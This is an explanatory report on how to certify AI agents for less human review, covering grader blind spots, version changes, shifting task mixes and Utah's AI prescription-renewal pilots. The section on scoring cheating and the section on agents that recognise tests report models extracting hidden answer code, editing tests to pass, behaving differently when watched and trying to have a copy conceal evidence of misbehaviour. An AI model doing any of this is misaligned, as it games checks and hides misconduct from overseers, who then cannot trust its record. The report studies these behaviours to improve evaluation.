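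If a grader never reports a failure, no correction works. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Counting all 100 conversations as successes would give an exact lower bound of 0.970. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A language model that also scored the conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220, but the gate didn't use its scores. The conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult situations, so ordinary customers would probably meet fewer defects.

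The company has to define success before it measures a grader's errors, and the definition can matter more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

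| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as success puts the estimate far outside the interval that METR computed when it counted it as failure. That interval accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for the choice of how to score cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

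The same choice can decide whether an agent is promoted. Suppose an agent passes all 60 tasks but edits the test in three of them. The exact lower bound is 0.951 if those three count as successes, 0.949 if the company leaves them out, and 0.876 if they count as failures. Only the first is above a threshold of 0.95. If there is no test to edit in live work, the agent would probably have failed those three tasks, so they should count as failures. The company should write this rule down before the trial.

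Where possible, the grader should check the agent's actions rather than its account of them. The *HealthCraft* study compared 264 verdicts from its language-model judge with the log of the agents' actions and found 63 disagreements. In 46 of these, the judge had given credit for an action that the log did not show as successful. For a trial of 59 tasks, having people check every outcome is often simplest and avoids the correction.

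### Records from an earlier version

A new model, prompt or tool can change an agent's success rate, and the old record then describes a different system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how this happened in March and April 2026 without any change to the underlying models. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance. Users complained, but Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback.

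*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations per task. The information in the agent's instructions affected the score more than the size of the model or the time limit did. The instructions ranged from no extra information to a full recipe, so a minor edit would usually have a smaller effect. About 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A team that compares a handful of runs before and after an edit will therefore often see a difference that the edit did not cause, or miss one that it did.

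After a change, the company can restart the record, pool the old and new outcomes, or count each old outcome as a fraction of a task. Suppose the old version succeeded on 100 of 100 tasks, the new one has done 20, and the threshold is 0.95.

| Method | Tasks counted | Exact bound if all 20 succeed | Chance that a new version with p = 0.90 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20 | 0.861 | 0% |
| Discount old tasks to 40% | 60 | 0.951 | 12% |
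| Pool | 120 | 0.975 | 39% |

Pooling is dangerous because old successes can hide new failures. Here the new version can fail once in its first 20 tasks and still pass. Discounting reduces the danger, but the result depends on the fraction used. At 38% instead of 40%, the agent would not pass. The two records don't determine the right fraction, so the company would need evidence of how much earlier updates changed the success rate.

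Restarting is the only one of the three that keeps the 5% cap, so it should be the default for any change that could affect the outcome. Pooling is reasonable when the change clearly can't affect it, such as a new colour scheme for the approval screen. Finding no significant difference between the versions is not enough to justify pooling, because small trials miss differences that matter. A team would need about 1,150 tasks on each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 92%.

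Restarting is easier if the team can replay old tasks in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The new version could attempt 59 old tasks overnight. The results count as a new trial only if the team did not use those tasks to tune the new version. Running both versions on the same tasks also makes the comparison between them more precise because, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

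All of this depends on the company knowing that something has changed. It should pin the model version where the provider allows it, and store the full configuration with each outcome. Checking a random sample after promotion is the main protection against changes the provider makes without notice.

### A different job after promotion

Even if the agent stays the same, its work may change. People tend to give a trusted agent harder cases and permissions it did not have during the trial, and to stop correcting its mistakes before they take effect.

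The earlier agent, which succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, is just above a threshold of 0.95 when one task in five is hard. If staff then send it more hard tasks, until they make up half its work, its success rate falls from 95.2% to 89.5%. At $100 per failure, its failures cost an average of $10.50 per task, twice as much as a review. The same arithmetic applies to a medical agent whose mix of patients changes.

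An average pass rate can hide large differences across types of task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24.8% of all runs in *HealthCraft* but only 1.0% of those involving multi-step workflows. A hospital that knew only the average would badly overestimate the agent's reliability on those workflows.

A changing mix of tasks also makes ordinary intervals unreliable. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The 95% intervals contained the full set's score 58% of the time when each sample came from only 12 of these combinations, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix.

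The remedy is a stratified record, which counts each kind of task separately, but each part of the record then contains few outcomes. If an agent succeeds at 59 of 59 tasks, the exact lower bound for the mix as a whole is just over 0.95.

| Kind of task | Record | Exact 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 of 40 | 0.928 |
| Medium | 14 of 14 | 0.807 |
| Hard | 5 of 5 | 0.549 |

None of the three reaches 0.95 by itself. At this rate, the company would need about 700 tasks to collect 59 hard ones. It can promote the agent on easy tasks first, after 19 more successes, and keep reviewing the others. It can also choose hard tasks for the trial instead of waiting for them to arrive.

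Merging the medium and hard tasks gives 19 successes in 19 tasks and a lower bound of 0.854, but this bound applies only while about a quarter of the merged tasks are hard. A Bayesian model can instead use results from one kind of task to help estimate reliability on another. With five hard tasks, its estimate for hard tasks would come mostly from easier ones, which is a poor basis for promoting the agent if failures on hard tasks do the most damage.

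Wider permissions are harder to account for because they make new kinds of failure possible. An agent that could only read a database during its trial had no chance to delete anything, so its record contains no evidence about deletions. Failures may also do more harm under wider permissions, in which case the reliability threshold has to be higher.

Losing the reviewer matters most when tasks build on each other. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a person corrects each mistake before the next step. Without that person, the agent completes a ten-step job with no mistakes only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). One early mistake, such as a wrong address in a customer file, can also spoil many later tasks, so failures cluster and the design effect grows.

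A trial gives better evidence when it resembles the work the agent will do after promotion. The agent can work in a sandbox with its future permissions, on whole tasks rather than single steps, while reviewers wait until the end to judge the result. Some differences will remain, so the company should start a new record after promotion, using randomly chosen live tasks.

### Agents that recognise a test

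An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. While evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These observations make it unsafe to assume that the model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is checking, although they do not establish how often it performs worse in that case.

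An agent may have one success rate, p₁, when it recognises a task as a test and another, p₂, when it does not. If it recognises every task in a trial as a test, the results measure only p₁. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 such tasks, the exact lower bound on p₁ is 0.997, but p₂ could still be 0.90 or 0.50. More tests of this kind would narrow the interval for p₁ without reducing the uncertainty about p₂. The confidence level doesn't cover that uncertainty, because it accounts only for the effect of chance on the tasks sampled, and the sample includes no tasks that the agent failed to recognise as tests.

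A company can measure a grader's errors by having people grade the same outcomes again, but it can check whether an agent behaves differently when watched only if it can observe the agent without the agent noticing. After promotion, the company can choose live tasks for review at random once the agent has finished them, so nothing in a task reveals whether people will review it. Those outcomes provide evidence about the agent's ordinary behaviour. Such evidence is much harder to get before promotion, when the agent has to wait for approval and can tell that a person will look at its work.

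A later model could therefore have a cleaner record because it behaves better or because it has learned to avoid detection. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because of the second possibility. Its evaluators could not rule out learned evasion with tests before release, and said that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

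## Two medical cases: accepting diagnoses and renewing prescriptions

Two recent medical projects had to decide when an AI agent's work could go ahead before a clinician had checked it. A hospital study in China used a one-sided lower bound. The state of Utah, which is testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, required an average for one company and published no figure for another.

### Accepting diagnoses on a lower bound

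In a November 2026 preprint, Qiu and colleagues tested an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. It runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. When the agent is ready to submit, the same model rereads the evidence without seeing the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The method then converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1.

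The hospital first runs the agent on a calibration set, a group of past cases with known diagnoses, and sets the cut-off at the score that half of them reach. Later cases at or above the cut-off skip review if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on the agent's accuracy in the accepted half of the calibration set is at least the 95% target. The agent can meet this condition with up to three errors in 150 accepted cases, but with none in 60.

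The hospital has to choose in advance what share of cases to accept. When Qiu and colleagues instead searched the calibration set for the cut-off that accepted the most cases, that cut-off met the target much less often on other cases.

The procedure tries the cheapest option first:

- Single run: the agent handles each case once, and the sufficiency score decides whether a clinician reviews it.
- Five runs: if the single run fails the test, the agent handles each case five times. The hospital ranks cases by how well the five diagnoses agree and accepts the consensus diagnosis.
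- Full review: if five runs fail too, clinicians review every case.

Qiu and colleagues tried this on four sets of cases. MIRA-v2 covers seven common acute conditions, CDM covers four causes of acute abdominal pain, and VivaBench covers nine groups of specialties. The fourth set covers liver cancer patients from a hospital in Chengdu, and for these cases the agent read existing records instead of questioning anyone. The researchers randomly split each set 200 times into a calibration set and a test set. A false certification is a split in which the agent passed on the calibration set but fell below 95% on the test set.

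| Cases | Calibration set | Accepted in it | Single run passes | False certification | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2 | 300 of 551 | 150 | 98.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| CDM | 300 of 599 | 150 | 17.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| VivaBench (90% target) | 150 of 274 | 75 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 120 of 181 | 60 | 28.0% | 0% | 72.0% |

On CDM, nearly all the splits that failed on a single run succeeded with the five-run option, but average compute rose to about 4.5 consultations per case, compared with 1.3 on MIRA-v2. On VivaBench, the single-run agent was right in only 55% of the cases it would have accepted. Larger models raised that to 81% and 86%, still below even the relaxed target.

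Qiu and colleagues point out that the error limit could double to 10% because both options use the same calibration set. Correcting for this would require 73 accepted cases without an error, but the liver cancer set had only 60.

### What 200 splits of the same cases can show

The 200 splits reshuffle the same patients, so they are not independent trials. Across all of MIRA-v2, the single-run agent made three errors in the 276 cases it would have accepted. A calibration set could contain all three errors and still pass, so a high pass rate was almost certain. The evidence is 273 correct diagnoses in 276, which gives a two-sided 95% Wilson interval of 96.9–99.6%.

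A simple count largely explains the CDM result too. The single-run agent made ten errors in 300 accepted cases. A calibration set of half the cases passes if it contains at most three of those errors. If each error is equally likely to land in either half, this happens 17% of the time, close to the reported 17.5%.

The 3.5% rate of false certification on CDM is seven splits out of 200, but only 35 splits passed on a single run. The seven very probably came from those 35, because the five-run option made only three errors in its 300 accepted cases, too few to bring a test set below 95%. If so, one in five single-run certifications failed on the test set.

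Reusing the cases makes this look worse than it would with new patients. When few of the ten errors fall in the calibration set, the rest must fall in the test set, and eight errors in about 150 cases are enough to miss the target. The agent was right in 96.7% of all 300 accepted cases, so these certifications may not have been mistakes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the negative correlation between the two sets, which only a trial on new patients would remove.

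With small calibration sets, the test usually rejected an agent that did well. In the liver cancer set, the agent was right in 90 of the 91 cases it would have accepted, yet 72% of splits ended in full review. With 60 accepted cases, a single error fails the test, so the agent passed only when its one error fell outside the calibration set. To allow one error, Wilson's formula requires 87 accepted cases, and therefore 174 calibration cases, which is nearly every patient in the set.

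Raising the target has a similar effect. With 150 accepted cases, only a perfect record has a Wilson lower bound above 98%. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would have a perfect record 22% of the time. When Qiu and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 98%, the share of splits ending in full review rose to 85.5% on MIRA-v2 and 88.5% on CDM. They conclude that 95% is about the highest target that 300 calibration cases can reliably support.

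### A looser bound, and different patients

The researchers also tested the agent on poorer evidence. In one version of the liver cancer records, they removed the radiologists' conclusions and left the descriptions of what the scans showed. The agent was then right in 94.5% of accepted cases, just under the target.

The paper compared the usual 95% bound with a looser one on these records. The looser bound uses z = 1.0, or about 84% confidence, and allows one error in 60. It certified the agent in 22.5% of splits, and all of these were false certifications because the agent missed the target on the test set. The 95% bound certified the agent in only 1.5% of splits, but these certifications were all false too. The stricter bound made passing rarer, but an agent that passed was no more likely to meet the target.

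The mix of patients mattered even more. The original 181 patients had one of two kinds of liver cancer, and 14% had the less common kind, intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma. Every case the agent accepted was the more common kind. Qiu and colleagues then added 333 patients, about half of whom had the less common cancer, which raised its share to 37%. The agent's success rate in accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 88.3%. In resampled groups, the success rate approached or fell below 95% once the less common cancer made up 20% of cases, not far above its natural share of 10–15%.

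When the researchers recalibrated on the new mix, the test sent more and more splits to full review. A hospital gets this protection only if it recalibrates, so Qiu and colleagues call for continued monitoring after launch.

Running the agent five times helps with only some errors. In one CDM case, the agent obtained the same ultrasound findings in all five runs and misread them in only one, so a consensus corrects the mistake. When the radiologists' conclusions were missing, the agent tended to make the same mistake in all five runs, so agreement between runs is no evidence in such cases that the diagnosis is right.

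The grading is also open to doubt because the same 4B model played the patient and the doctor, scored the evidence and judged the final diagnosis. A larger model disagreed with its verdicts on three of the 551 MIRA-v2 cases and four of 100 CDM cases. On CDM, the single-run agent was only 1.7 percentage points above the target, so using a different judge could change whether it passes.

The study also needs independent replication. Che Sun, a co-first author who ran the agent experiments and statistical analyses, works for the device maker Shenzhen Mindray Bio-Medical Electronics. According to the preprint, the company did not fund the study or influence its design or analysis. The team registered its methods publicly only after finishing the main analyses.

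Finally, the researchers used the same 95% target for every set rather than deriving it from the harm of a wrong diagnosis and the burden of a review. By the cost formula for thresholds, 95% is right if the harm is 20 times the burden. For a missed appendicitis, the ratio is surely higher. Qiu and colleagues leave it to hospitals to adjust the target to the harm that errors cause, but their own calibration sets were already too small for a 98% target.

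### Legion Health: an average in two stages

Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a prescription renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company for up to a year while it collects data. Legion Health has an agreement for an AI system that renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The system can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

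The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarizes the rule for reducing review. A physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement with the system must exceed 98%. Physicians check the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. The company then moves to reviewing random monthly samples.

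Both figures are averages. Four disagreements in 250 give 98.4%, which passes, although the 95% lower bound on the true agreement rate is only about 96.5%. If the state required the lower bound to exceed 98%, it could allow at most one disagreement. In the second stage, up to nine disagreements in 1,000 pass under the average, but at most four would pass if the lower bound had to exceed 99%. The exact and Wilson methods give the same maximum numbers of disagreements here.

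| True agreement rate | Passes first stage as written | Passes if the bound must exceed 98% | Passes second stage as written | Passes if the bound must exceed 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 44% | 3.9% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 89% | 29% | 46% | 2.9% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 64% | 97% | 44% |

A system with a true rate of 97% has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second. The second stage therefore catches most of the systems that the first wrongly passes, but only after patients have received their medicine. Over 1,000 requests, physicians would disagree with such a system about 30 times. The state could reduce that number by restoring prior review at the tenth disagreement, when the system can no longer pass. At 97%, that would happen after about 330 requests.

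A rule based on the bound would also have a drawback, because a system at 99% would pass the first stage only 29% of the time. For renewals of familiar medicines, where a physician checks soon afterwards and can reverse a mistake, the average may be reasonable for deciding when to end the first stage. It is harder to defend in the second stage, which ends the review of every case, because a system exactly at the 99% standard passes nearly half the time.

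### Doctronic: fixed lengths and no published figures

Utah's earlier agreement, with the company Doctronic, covers about 190 common medicines, including drugs for asthma and high blood pressure. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, and the system went live in January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

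The phases resemble Legion's, but they count patients rather than requests. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes out, and for the next 1,000, they review every decision after it goes out. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Under the agreement, Doctronic must measure three things in the first phase: how often the system approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with its decision, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The company and the state fixed the length of the trial in advance, but they didn't set a value that any of these measures must reach for the system to pass.

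Press reports have described the first phase as covering 250 prescriptions per drug class, which differs from the signed agreement but matches a later amendment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each advance. The threshold on that page is in prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement's is in patients. The page also reports that the state removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs.

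Counting each group of medicines separately is better than pooling them. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. But counting prescriptions is worse than counting patients. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. A patient's renewals depend on the same medical history, so 250 renewals contain less information than 250 patients would.

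The system may also change during the count. Doctronic's safety plan includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and updating the system regularly, but it has no rule for restarting the count afterwards. Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does set a figure in its newer agreements. Systems that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla Health's for mild acne, must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must send the patient to a clinician. A system with 12 disagreements in 250 cases would meet the 95% target, though the exact lower bound on its agreement rate would be 92.3%. The target is lower than Legion's, even though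 starting a treatment is riskier than renewing one. However, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is weaker than it looks because only patients who have such a condition test it. If 20 of the 250 patients have one and the system catches all 20, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 13.9%.

### Three agreement rates from one set of data

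In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

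A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare. This procedure can only raise the rate, because nobody reviewed the first physician's approvals again. The second physician overruled about two thirds of the first's objections, so physicians often disagree about these cases, and a second reader might also have questioned some of the approvals.

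Physicians agreed with the system's decision in only 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 85% of cases when referrals are counted too. The same data give an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on the definition. A company whose rule counts only recommended renewals can raise its score by referring more of the doubtful cases, which is safe for patients but defeats the purpose of the system.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, nobody can compute a bound. If physicians had agreed with 91 of 100 recommended renewals, the exact lower bound would be about 85%, and if they had agreed with 910 of 1,000, it would be about 89%. The state could make the calculation possible by publishing the counts for each group of medicines alongside the percentages.

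Even so, the 91% is far below the rate Legion must achieve. If a system's true agreement rate were 98%, reviewers would object to nine or more of its 100 recommendations in about one of every 5,000 trials. At 97%, the most favourable of the three figures, Doctronic's system would have a 13% chance of passing Legion's first stage. The comparison is rough because the two systems handle different medicines, but it suggests that Legion's target may be hard for any system to reach if Legion's reviewers disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's did.

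Doctronic's application had cited a higher rate of agreement, from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations that both founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, which gives an exact lower bound of 98.2%. But the study covered urgent-care treatment plans, not renewals, and defined agreement differently, so its bound didn't apply to how often physicians in Utah would accept the system's recommendations.

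### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the Doctronic programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

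The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials declined to suspend the programme because a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that the system must check for side effects and interactions in every phase and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data.

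This addresses the worry about immediate danger, but not when prior review may end. The reply requires "consistent safety" in the first phase but gives no number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it usually requires a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter, and that it publishes each agreement so the public can see the standard. Doctronic's agreement contains no such rate.

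Part of the board's objection would remain even with a strict lower bound. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might see nothing wrong and agree, much as the diagnostic agent repeated the same error five times when the evidence was missing. A high agreement rate can't rule this out. The state could test for it by having physicians interview a random sample of patients themselves and compare their decisions with the AI's.

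The absence of reported harm is also weaker evidence than it seems. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as carrying minor-to-moderate risk at most. But physicians were approving every renewal, so the record shows how the system and a physician perform together. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

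Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported. Doctronic's own physicians had supplied the reviews, and the state had begun an independent review. The office and the medical board had also set up a joint working group. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* already advertised the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but the pilot had not reached that stage.

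The programme has since grown. Utah now has renewal pilots with Doctronic, Legion and August AI, and new-treatment pilots with Nolla and Expect Fitness. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's twelve months ran out on 24 October 2026. On that day, the state's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and announced none.
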